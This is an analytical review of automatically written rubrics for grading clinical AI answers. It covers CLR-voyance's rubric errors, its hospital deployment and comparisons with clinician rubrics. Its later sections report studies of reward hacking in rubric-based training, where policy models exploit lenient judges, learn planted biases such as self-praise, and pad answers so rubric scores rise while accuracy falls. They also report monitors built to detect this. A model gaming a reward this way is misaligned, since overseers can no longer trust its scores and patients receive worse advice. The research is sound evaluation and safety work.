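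Nearly all the comments about fabrication and heart attacks came from one family doctor. Judging by the published percentages, this doctor reviewed about 66 cases, and the invented 45-year-old appeared in about a fifth of them. The other family doctor left only one comment, and the surgeons left few. Their cases may still have contained such errors, since one surgeon recorded the 91-year-old with the wrong age.

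Nagar and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had memorised the case of the 45-year-old before they trained it. They could test this by giving the original model the same 14 records. If the invented patient appeared less often in its output than in the trained model's, the training would have made the problem worse.

The benchmark barely registers these errors. On the test set, CLR-voyance-8B triggered negative criteria 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues present this as an improvement in safety. But the oracle wrote the criteria before seeing any answers, so it could not have predicted that one would describe a heart attack in an invented patient. An answer can make such an error in one paragraph and still earn most of its points in the others.

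### Six months in a hospital

Nagar and colleagues report that an unnamed public hospital has used CLR-voyance-8B for more than six months. A five-month pilot had shown that a model trained on the hospital's own notes imitated the doctors' style but did badly on sections that require reasoning, such as the assessment and the plan. CLR-voyance-8B now drafts those sections. Clinicians choose which parts of a note to assign to it and can edit each draft before saving it to the patient's record. The hospital runs the system on its own computers, which can't support a larger model at the required speed.

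The main figure given for this deployment is 1.03 trillion tokens processed. Over six months, that equals about 86,000 maximum-length prompts a day. This fits the claim of thousands of notes a day only if the system rereads the patient's record many times for each note. The total shows heavy use, but most of the tokens are probably text the model read rather than advice it wrote.

Nagar and colleagues report no patient outcomes from the hospital, so there is no evidence yet on whether the system changed how patients fared. They also don't say how often clinicians accepted, edited or rejected the drafts, or how many errors reached the record. The edit rate would be the easiest of these to publish, but a low rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that busy clinicians didn't check them. The decision times in the preference study make the second explanation plausible. If the hospital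 had introduced the system on some wards before others, it could have compared errors and readmissions between them.

Outsiders can check little of this. Nagar and colleagues have not published the model weights, rubrics, answers, prepared patient records or physicians' verdicts, citing confidentiality agreements and patient privacy. They say that the paper's reviewers received anonymised code and data. The outside researcher who rebuilt the pipeline with coding agents also retrained a model, but Nagar and colleagues don't report its score. The main result would be much stronger if a replication also reached about 78% before merging and 85% afterwards. No independent replication, published reply or outside account of the deployment is easy to find, though the paper dates only from May 2026.

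## Errors in automatically written rubrics

A score can be misleading even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, because the criteria may be wrong. The best evidence about such errors in CLR-voyance comes from physicians' reviews of its rubrics and from four cases that Nagar and colleagues published in detail.

### What the physicians accepted

The two surgeons and two family doctors completed 230 reviews covering 101 patients. They saw the record, the question, the oracle's reference answer and the criteria, and had to mark each criterion suitable or not suitable. They could also reword, add and reorder criteria. The software hid the answer they would later grade until they had finished reviewing the rubric, though they could still edit the rubric after reading the answer.

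| | Surgeons, spine cases | Family doctors, obesity cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 103 | 127 |
| Criteria accepted | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| Criteria reworded | 3.4% | 0% |
| Criteria added, as a share of the oracle's | 2.7% | 0% |

One of the two surgeons edited the rubric in 44 of 52 reviews, rewording 33 criteria and adding 30. The other reworded five, added none and rejected 51. The published percentages imply that the two together rejected about 190 criteria, so the first surgeon must have rejected around 140, roughly a quarter of those they reviewed. The second accepted about 91%, close to the family doctors' rate. The lower acceptance rate for spine cases may therefore be due more to one demanding reviewer than to worse rubrics.

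A 94% acceptance rate can mean that the criteria were good or that the reviewers accepted them without checking closely. Accepting a criterion takes one click, which is easier than working out what is wrong and rewording it. The family doctors changed no wording in 127 reviews, and one of them left a single comment across 676 criteria. None of the four physicians rejected any of the 230 questions as clinically invalid. Nagar and colleagues take this as direct support for their design, but reviewers who weren't looking for bad questions would have produced the same result.

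They also report that physicians reordered almost every list and that 96.1% of the reviewed obesity rubrics had an accuracy criterion at the top. But they say the oracle was meant to put accuracy first, so a physician who moved nothing would have produced the same figure. The software counted each reviewer's clicks and edits, and publishing those counts would help. A stronger test would be to plant criteria from other patients' rubrics and see how many the reviewers reject.

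The physicians never saw the point weights, so they approved only the wording of the criteria, not how much each one counts or whether it adds or subtracts points.

### A penalty for good advice

One of the published cases shows why the hidden weights matter. A woman has come to the labour ward as an urgent admission, with a haemoglobin of 11.7 g/dL, just below the laboratory's lower limit of 12. The question asks which drugs to start to manage possible complications and help her recover after the birth. The reference answer recommends oxytocin, iron tablets, intravenous fluid and acetaminophen. The rubric has ten criteria, two on each axis:

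| Axis | Points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | +8, +10 |
| Completeness | +7, −5 |
| Communication quality | +6, +7 |
| Context awareness | +9, +8 |
| Instruction following | +5, +10 |

The criterion worth −5 reads "mentions appropriate dosing or administration routes for each medication", which is something a good answer should do. The oracle's instructions require a negative criterion to describe bad behaviour, such as mentioning the wrong medication. CLR-voyance-8B's answer met all ten criteria, so it lost points for giving the doses:

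positive points = 8 + 10 + 7 + 6 + 7 + 9 + 8 + 5 + 10 = 70

score = (70 − 5) ÷ 70 = 65/70 = 0.929

The same answer without the doses or routes would have scored 70/70, or 1. If the criterion had been worth +5, the full answer would have scored 75/75, or 1, and the one without doses or routes 70/75, or 0.933, so the wrong sign nearly swaps the two scores.

Nagar and colleagues note that the criterion is positively worded but still present the case as an example of the rubric working well. They also mention two negative criteria, although their list of weights contains only one and the score is consistent with only one.

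The score of another published case is also inconsistent with its reported grading. The patient was recovering from surgery and taking several painkillers. The answer reportedly missed one criterion, worth 5 points, and scored 0.903. If the weights are whole numbers and the answer lost no other points, this score is impossible, because a total of 51 points gives 0.902 and a total of 52 gives 0.904. The answer may also have met a negative criterion, or the score may have been copied by mistake from the emergency-observation case, which also scored 0.903.

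Nobody has reported how often criteria have the wrong sign, and the physicians couldn't have noticed these errors. An easy check would be to grade the oracle's reference answer against the rubric and flag every negative criterion it meets. The labour-ward reference specifies intravenous oxytocin and oral iron, so it might well have met the faulty criterion. Nagar and colleagues don't describe such a check.

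*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) avoids weights with the wrong sign by allowing only positive ones. Every criterion in its rubrics for clinical notes starts with "Reward for". But a dangerous statement can then lower the score only if some criterion gives points for leaving it out.

### Criteria that quote the future

Physicians reviewing the rubrics also found criteria that cited events from after the decision point, despite the instruction never to mention the future. Nagar and colleagues say there were a small number of these, but give no count or example. They acknowledge that such criteria could penalise a reasonable answer.

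Suppose a rubric has 60 positive points, and 8 of them require the answer to mention a transfer to intensive care that happened the next day. An answer based only on the record so far can score at most 52/60, or 0.87, unless it guesses the transfer. Every model that doesn't guess loses the same 8 points, so the error may not affect a comparison between models much, but a model that routinely predicts transfers gets those points for guessing.

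Less obvious leaks, like the possible one about the length of the emergency-observation stay, are harder to count.

To fix this, Nagar and colleagues inserted the physicians' edited rubrics into the oracle's prompt as examples. They say this tightened the rule for later rubrics, but they don't report the number of leaked criteria before and after. The available evidence suggests only a modest effect. *RubricRAG* (2026), a study of rubric generation, found that a few examples in the prompt made models' rubrics only slightly more like human-written ones. In CLR-voyance, giving the judge examples of physicians' verdicts made almost no difference. One surgeon also wrote 33 of the 38 rewordings and all the additions, so the oracle mostly picks up that surgeon's preferences from the edits.

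A more direct fix would be to give a second model each criterion along with only the earlier record, and ask it whether a doctor could have met the criterion at that point. A program could also search the criteria for drugs, tests and times that appear only in the later record. Neither method would catch everything. For example, a criterion might require a dose of 750 mg that was taken from the later record but looks like one a doctor could have chosen earlier.

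### The same criterion twice

One surgeon flagged two criteria as repeats. Nagar and colleagues describe the effect as inflating the denominator of the score, but a repeated criterion also adds to the numerator whenever an answer meets it. In effect, it doubles the criterion's weight. For the made-up vancomycin rubric, with +10 for lowering the dose, +5 for repeat tests and −5 for suggesting a harmful painkiller, listing the dose criterion twice changes the scores like this:

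| Answer | Original rubric | Dose criterion listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the dose, asks for tests | 15/15 = 1.00 | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| Lowers the dose only | 10/15 = 0.67 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Asks for tests only | 5/15 = 0.33 | 5/25 = 0.20 |
| Lowers the dose, asks for tests, suggests the painkiller | 10/15 = 0.67 | 20/25 = 0.80 |

The repeated criterion raises the score of an answer that omits the tests and lowers the score of one that includes only the tests. It also reduces the penalty for the harmful suggestion, the painkiller, from 0.33 to 0.20.

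Nagar and colleagues have since added a step that removes duplicates automatically. They give no results for it, but a program should easily find criteria with identical wording. Criteria that overlap in meaning, like the two about diagnosis and documentation in the emergency-observation case, are harder to find. One way would be to grade a few hundred answers to the same kind of question and look for pairs of criteria that nearly always receive the same verdict.

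### Missing criteria

The 30 criteria the heavy editor added are the best record of what the oracle left out. Eight require a clinical examination, for instance of the spine and nerves, as the first step. Seven concern care after an operation, such as recognising that the patient has just had spinal surgery, preventing blood clots and planning pain relief. Three require a structured answer, and the paper doesn't describe the rest.

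The examinations may be missing because MIMIC-IV lacks progress notes, where a doctor would normally record a test of the patient's reflexes.

CLR-voyance-8B's answers met 25 of the 30 new criteria. Nagar and colleagues conclude that the gaps were in the rubrics, not the answers, and that the model had been doing useful things without earning points for them. That may be partly right, but they also say the answers prompted the new criteria, which suggests that the surgeon wrote some of them after reading the answers. Those criteria would naturally describe things the answers already contained.

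A rubric that lacks a necessary criterion can also fail to penalise a dangerous answer. In the published painkiller case, the patient had prescriptions for both ketorolac and ibuprofen, two anti-inflammatory drugs that doctors normally avoid combining because each can cause bleeding and kidney damage. In the published excerpt, the answer discusses those risks but proposes ibuprofen to reduce the need for opioids, and doesn't warn against taking the two together. It still earned 9 points for addressing interactions between the patient's drugs. The summary of the oracle's reference answer doesn't mention the combination either. The hospital team had prescribed both drugs, so a rubric based on the team's actions was unlikely to penalise combining them.

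Physicians who write rubrics also leave things out. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting errors in answers. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark. A second model inserted one error into each answer, drawn from a list of 13 types, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and left the rest unchanged. Twelve clinicians and medical students checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their judgments, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

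On all three benchmarks, the damaged answer most often received the same score as the original. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in a 0.599 share of pairs, counting ties as half, where 0.5 means no discrimination. The original therefore scored higher about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. Results on HealthBench Professional were close to chance, perhaps because it averages about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench. Ties were also the most common result when two other judges regraded some of the HealthBench answers.

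The rubrics were better at catching errors that their writers could anticipate, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait. They were bad at catching wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, although the reviewing clinicians agreed that these could change a patient's care. A writer who expects the answer to recommend a drug can easily include a criterion for the drug but omit one for the dose.

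Farrow and colleagues also tried a fix that doesn't require anticipating the error. A program splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and flags those the evidence doesn't support. They tested it on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, excluding errors of omission. It selected the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubrics had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified those flags, so they may be false alarms or real mistakes by o3. Until someone does, the method is better suited to choosing answers for a doctor to review than to deducting points automatically.

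### Safety criteria that physicians rejected

The rubrics the physicians reviewed contained 71 criteria with negative weights, meant to penalise unsafe behaviour such as unfounded confidence in a diagnosis. The physicians kept 27 of these (38%), compared with about 91% of the positive criteria. So at most 27 of the 230 reviews had a safety penalty that a physician had approved.

The simplest explanation is that the oracle is bad at predicting harmful mistakes. This would fit the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, in which removing the pitfalls made no difference to training. Another possible explanation is that the weights were hidden. For example, "recommends a clot-dissolving drug without evidence of a heart attack" is a sensible criterion if its weight is −8, but a careful doctor who couldn't see the weight would reject it because it seems to ask for the mistake.

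The written instructions may have added to the confusion. Their example of a negative criterion was "Model does NOT mention X", to be marked accurate if X is missing, whereas the oracle's instructions call for a description of the bad behaviour itself. A physician who expected one format and read the other could easily have given the opposite verdict. The 38% therefore can't show how good the safety criteria were. Finding out would require a second review with the weights visible.

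The physicians judged that CLR-voyance-8B's answers met a negative criterion 14 times. Even out of all 71, that is 20%, compared with the 1.3% that the automated judge recorded on the test set. The two figures may use different denominators, and some of the 14 criteria may be wrongly signed, like the dosing criterion. If neither explains the difference, the judge fails to detect most of the unsafe behaviour that physicians notice.

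Nagar and colleagues propose adding standard criteria on drug interactions and on adjusting treatment for age, since the physicians' comments often mentioned both. They haven't reported testing this, but Farrow and colleagues tried something similar by turning each type of planted error into its own criterion. On a subset of HealthBench, these criteria detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of needless emergency referrals and 61.8% of treatment errors, a large improvement over the original rubrics, which often missed these errors. The criteria also produced false alarms. The judge often labelled real studies as fabricated, particularly ones published after its training data ended. The test also favoured the new criteria, because each one described exactly the type of error that the researchers had planted.

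Rubric writers can also include safety criteria for each question. The guidelines for *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, require each rubric to define what an ideal answer must avoid as well as what it must include. Each rubric must also be clear enough for a pre-medical student to apply without expert judgment. A criterion such as "does not recommend more than 4 g of acetaminophen a day" would meet that requirement, but "avoids unsafe dosing" would not, because the student would have to know which doses are unsafe.

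### The fixed fallback rubric

If the program can't read the rubric that the oracle wrote, the judge uses the same six criteria for every patient:

| Criterion, shortened | Axis | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the answer with clinical accuracy | Accuracy | +10 |
| Mentions supporting evidence from the patient's timeline | Completeness | +8 |
| Uses clear, concise language for professionals | Communication quality | +7 |
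| Refers to relevant context, such as the identified source in the record | Context awareness | +9 |
| Refers to unnecessary or imprecise information | Completeness | −6 |
| Provides a reasoning section and a final answer | Instruction following | +5 |

An answer with clear language and the right format earns 12 of the 39 positive points, or 0.31, whatever it recommends. The format points are also odd because the oracle's instructions say that rubrics don't need them.

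The criterion worth 9 points has a more serious defect. In CLR-voyance, "source" means the later events behind the reference answer, which the policy model can't see. A judge that took the wording literally would give at most 30 of 39 points (0.77) to any answer that didn't guess the source. A more lenient judge would accept any relevant entry from the earlier record. The fallback may therefore introduce hindsight leakage in every case where it applies.

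Nagar and colleagues don't report how often the program falls back on these criteria. If it does so in only one case in a thousand, the problem is minor.

There is good evidence that generic criteria detect fewer errors than criteria that check specific facts. Farrow and colleagues started with detailed rubrics for medical questions that each had a correct and a false answer. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the rubrics' ability to separate the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662 on the same scale as before, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Generic criteria also made the result depend more on the judge's medical knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses a fixed generic rubric only as a baseline for comparison with its own method.

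The obvious fix is to have the oracle write the rubric again, as it already does up to three times when a question comes out in the wrong format. If that fails, dropping the case would make little difference in a dataset of thousands. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure for a related problem, uncertainty about the reference answer. Several models answer the question, and if they disagree too much, the system searches medical databases and builds a new reference answer before any criteria are written. This could help with hard questions, but it wouldn't fix a rubric that the program can't parse.

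### Clinician-written and model-written rubrics compared

Errors in model-written rubrics would matter less if those rubrics led to the same scores as clinicians' rubrics. Shah and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of the two, using 823 patient encounters, 736 of them real. They studied Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's program for turning recorded visits into chart entries. Two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each encounter, and o3 wrote a third.

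The clinicians' rubrics, unlike those from o3, had to pass a test. Each clinician compared three to five notes from the same visit and chose the best and the worst. An automated scorer then graded both notes three times, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of the clinicians' 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some of the others may have been early drafts, but almost half failed, which shows that even doctors find it hard to turn a preference into criteria that a program can apply.

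The researchers then ran seven versions of Hyperscribe, each producing ten notes per encounter, and ranked the notes by each rubric's scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ten notes make 45 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put 71% of the pairs in the same order.

| Hyperscribe version | Median score | Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Tau, clinician's and o3's rubrics |
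|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other clearly more than with o3's. The gap disappeared from version 5 onward, when newer models had improved the notes. Shah and colleagues attribute this to better rubrics from o3 and to most notes now scoring near the maximum, which left less to rank them by.

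The second reason doesn't fit the paper's own description. The paper reports that o3 produced 823 rubrics, one for each encounter, so the same rubrics graded all seven versions and only the notes changed. The rise in agreement with o3 must therefore come from the notes or from how the scorer handled them. A cautious reading is that o3's rubrics were worse than a second clinician's when the notes varied in quality, and about as good when nearly all the notes were good. The first four versions are the more relevant test for finding bad answers.

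Some of the agreement also arose because every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what was already in the chart. These two made up at least a third of each of o3's rubrics, which had only four to six criteria.

Clinician-written rubrics cost far more than those written by o3. Clinicians spent 919 hours on theirs, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, which comes to $29.50 each at $100 an hour. The study used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, so each one it used cost about $56. The o3 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or 2 cents each. Shah and colleagues suggest using model-written rubrics for routine testing and keeping enough clinician-written ones to check them against, which seems reasonable at those prices.

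Their result may not carry over to CLR-voyance, because their rubrics check whether a note faithfully records a conversation, and the transcript contains everything needed to write those rubrics. Deciding what a patient needs next is much less clear-cut. Canvas Medical also funded the study and employs several of its authors.

Other comparisons are less favourable to models or harder to interpret. *RubricRAG* found that models without examples or extra training wrote rubrics that shared little wording with HealthBench's and matched their meaning only moderately. Fine-tuning on human-written rubrics brought the wording much closer but improved the meaning less, so a model can evidently learn physicians' phrasing without choosing the same criteria. Retrieving relevant material before writing also helped. However, a rubric can differ from the physicians' version and still be good, so similarity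 is only a rough guide to quality. According to Farrow and colleagues' summary of RIFT, a classification of rubric failures, model-written rubrics are broad but imprecise, while human-written ones are reliable but rigid.

Training results show a smaller difference. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model trained on criteria that o3-mini wrote from reference answers scored about a point higher on HealthBench than one trained on the physicians' criteria. But both models were also scored with HealthBench's rubrics, which often miss planted errors and so would also miss some of what a model might have learned from the physicians' criteria.

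Nagar and colleagues could apply the best-and-worst test to their own rubrics with very little extra work. Both parts of their study used the same patients, so for many patients they have a rubric, several models' answers and a physician's choice between those answers. They could count how often the rubric scores the physician's preferred answer higher, first with the oracle's criteria and then with the surgeon's edited version. The physicians made many of those choices within seconds, so for a fair test some physicians would have to choose again more slowly.

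## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

A mistake in a rubric or a judge gives some answers the wrong mark. This does more harm in training than in testing, because GRPO makes whatever earned high marks more common, and the policy model can end up mostly producing answers that score well because of the mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

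The cause can be judge error or rubric omission. Suppose a criterion for the vancomycin patient gives points for lowering the dose and explaining that creatinine is rising. If the judge wrongly passes answers that lack the explanation, the reward gives the policy model no incentive to include it. Rubric omission can do damage even if every verdict is correct. If no criterion covers painkillers that harm the kidneys, an answer that recommends one can still earn full marks.

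### A weak training judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, twice on 12,519 medical prompts with automatically written rubrics. The two runs differed only in the judge, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini in one and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in the other. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later graded the same answers against the same criteria, so any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's came from the judging.

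When grading the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and passed 10.3% that the panel failed. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 92.1% and 4.8%.

In the weak-judge run, the training reward kept rising to the end, but the panel's score levelled off around step 250. The researchers also tested both models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria.

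| Training step | Weak judge: panel's score (%) | Weak judge: HealthBench (%) | Strong judge: HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its HealthBench gain after step 200, but the loss calculated from their published scores is 19%. The model still finished 6 points above the untrained model, so the second half of training erased only part of the gain from the first. They ran each setting only once, so the 1.5-point decline could be partly chance. The 4-point gap between the two runs at the end is harder to attribute to chance.

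To measure judge error directly, they compared each checkpoint with the one 25 steps earlier and looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

This rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Larger policy models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak judge.

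Some of that rise may come from how the exploitation rate is calculated. The policy model writes new answers at every checkpoint, so some verdicts flip by chance. Once real progress stops, most new credits come from these chance flips, and a judge that passes many bad answers will have a high exploitation rate even if the policy model is no better at exploiting it. This problem doesn't affect the panel's flat score or the HealthBench results.

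The panel can also be wrong. Measured against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, its members had macro-F1 scores between 79.7 and 80.9. The strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2, and the weak one scored 76.3. Since gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credits it gave during training that the panel rejected may have been correct.

### What the judges let through

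Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from these runs and two similar science runs into three kinds of mistake. The examples here are made up.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Lowers the dose and repeats the drug level | Lowers the dose |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains that failing kidneys clear less vancomycin | Says to allow for kidney function |
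| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | Orders a vancomycin level | Recommends regular blood tests |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions used to classify the mistakes. It was also on the panel, so it was explaining why its own verdicts were right.

Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should prevent many of the mistakes in the first row. But it would also create more small items that are each credited separately, which makes rubric omission worse.

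### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a known bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the score if the answer had a particular feature. Because they recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the policy model, Qwen3-4B, began to exploit the bonus.

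They tried four features on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, three of them on HealthBench:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Hacking began at step | HealthBench score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Warm closing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Specific wording, such as "feel free" | 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise of the answer itself | 460 | 36.1 |

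The untrained model scored 42.8%, so the model that learned to praise its own answers ended up worse than before training, although hacking began later in that run than in the others. A bonus for a fixed format produced no hacking on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely wrote in that format and so rarely received the bonus.

Wang and colleagues explain the different starting points by how often a feature occurred in good answers early in training. If a feature is already more common in good answers, training reinforces it before the policy model has had time to respond to the bonus. Warm closings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and self-praise was more common in bad ones. The pattern roughly holds across all six runs, but six is few. They didn't test length, but if their explanation is right, a judge's bias toward long answers should take effect early, because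 longer answers usually cover more.

A bonus of 0.5 is large for one phrase, since the rubric score seems to go no higher than 1. The starting points ranked in a similar order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Real judges have several weaker biases at once, which the experiment doesn't cover.

### Catching it during training

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches the training log for reward hacking. The agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often that shortcut occurs at different steps, and then searches for the step where it became common.

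Across the six runs, the agent's estimates of when the change began were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in one run where the change was gradual. On HealthBench, it estimated the three starting points as steps 75, 86 and 454, each within 7 steps of the reference. General coding agents given the same logs were off by a total of 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors, which judged 16 checkpoints one at a time, raised no alarm in any of the three HealthBench runs. A polite closing looks harmless in a single answer, and only comparing answers over time shows that nearly all of them have gained one.

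The agent costs about 5 cents per run, so there is little reason not to use something like it. But all six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. The planted features also leave obvious traces in the text, unlike a gradual drop in warnings about drug interactions, which leaves no repeated phrase to count.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They give the policy model the rubric, have it write ten answers, and measure how likely the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

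gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

A gap of −0.3, for example, means that each token is on average 0.74 times as likely without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy model learns to write what rubrics reward without seeing them. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, at nearly the same step where the panel's score peaked. Stopping there would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for training to the end. The benefit is modest, and the check can't detect rubric omission because it measures only how close the model has come to writing what the rubric rewards.

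### Higher marks for a worse answer

To study rubric omission, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model from the strong-judge run with the untrained model on 500 medical prompts. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7, and repeated the exercise on HealthBench:

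| Rating without a rubric | Own prompts, before | Own prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Answers to their own prompts grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and answers on HealthBench grew from 2,100 to 3,400. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. Where both kinds of judging produced a majority winner, the trained model won 68% of comparisons when judged with the rubric and 43% when judged without it.

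The rating instructions favoured the untrained model because they required judges to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice and offsets model judges' usual bias towards length, but different instructions could have led to a smaller reversal.

The trained model's factual correctness seems to have declined mainly because the model says more. Answers that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. The additional errors still matter because a wrong dose can harm a patient however long the answer is.

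### Why it matters that most criteria reward presence

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric criteria. Presence criteria give points for something the answer contains, such as three symptoms, a disclaimer or plain language, while absence criteria give points for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented fact. In the training rubrics, presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

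If a rubric has only presence criteria, adding a sentence can raise the score but will rarely lower it. A policy model that can't see the rubric can therefore raise its expected score by adding anything a rubric might plausibly reward. An answer earns no points for a required statement it gets wrong, but it also loses none for mistakes in anything else it says.

The few absence criteria also do little to deter errors, because each one is all or nothing. An answer with one false statement already fails "contains no incorrect statements", so a second false statement loses no further points on that criterion. Only 36.2% of the untrained model's answers, by weight, met criteria of this kind, so these criteria did not penalize further errors in most answers. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from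 51.6% to 49.6%.

HealthBench gives more weight to absence and showed a weaker reversal, which fits this explanation. But the comparison proves little, because the answers on HealthBench also grew less. Training on the same prompts with more weight on absence would test the explanation directly, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Listing every diagnosis

In a made-up example, a model has to explain why the vancomycin patient's creatinine has risen. The rubric gives 8 points for accuracy if the answer ranks kidney injury from vancomycin as the most likely cause. It also gives 3 completeness points for each of four causes the answer mentions: vancomycin, dehydration, a blocked urinary tract, and an allergic reaction in the kidney. The maximum score is 20.

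| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only dehydration | 0/8 | 3/12 | 0.15 |
| Names only vancomycin | 8/8 | 3/12 | 0.55 |
| Lists all four, dehydration first | 0/8 | 12/12 | 0.60 |
| Lists all four, vancomycin first | 8/8 | 12/12 | 1.00 |

The long answer with the wrong conclusion scores higher than the short answer with the right one. If these four answers form a GRPO group, their average score is 0.575, so the update makes the long wrong answer slightly more likely and the short right one slightly less likely.

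Suppose the policy model picks the right cause half the time, and training teaches it only to list all four causes. Completeness rises from 25% to 100% and the average score from 0.35 to 0.80, while accuracy stays at 50%. A stronger judge would not help, because the judge's verdicts are all correct.

### Criteria that stand or fall together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up the points. Under a weighted sum, an answer can miss the decision that matters and make up the loss with easy items, as the list of causes does. A protocol-level rubric instead sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the steps of care. In triage, for example, these steps are ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

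score = weight of the groups fully met ÷ weight of all groups

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as advice that delays urgent care, which cancels the group's points regardless of what else the answer contains. A language model writes the groups once, before training. If all five criteria in the creatinine example formed one group, the long answer with vancomycin first would score 1 and the other three answers would score 0. This would deny credit to the wrong list, but also to the short right answer.

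The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with different rewards, three times with each reward, and tested it on HealthBench for "coverage", the score on the criteria written for each conversation, and "appropriateness", the score on the physicians' consensus criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used to score answers during training, judged both.

| Reward in training | Coverage (%) | Appropriateness (%) | Average length (characters) |
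|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One rating for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
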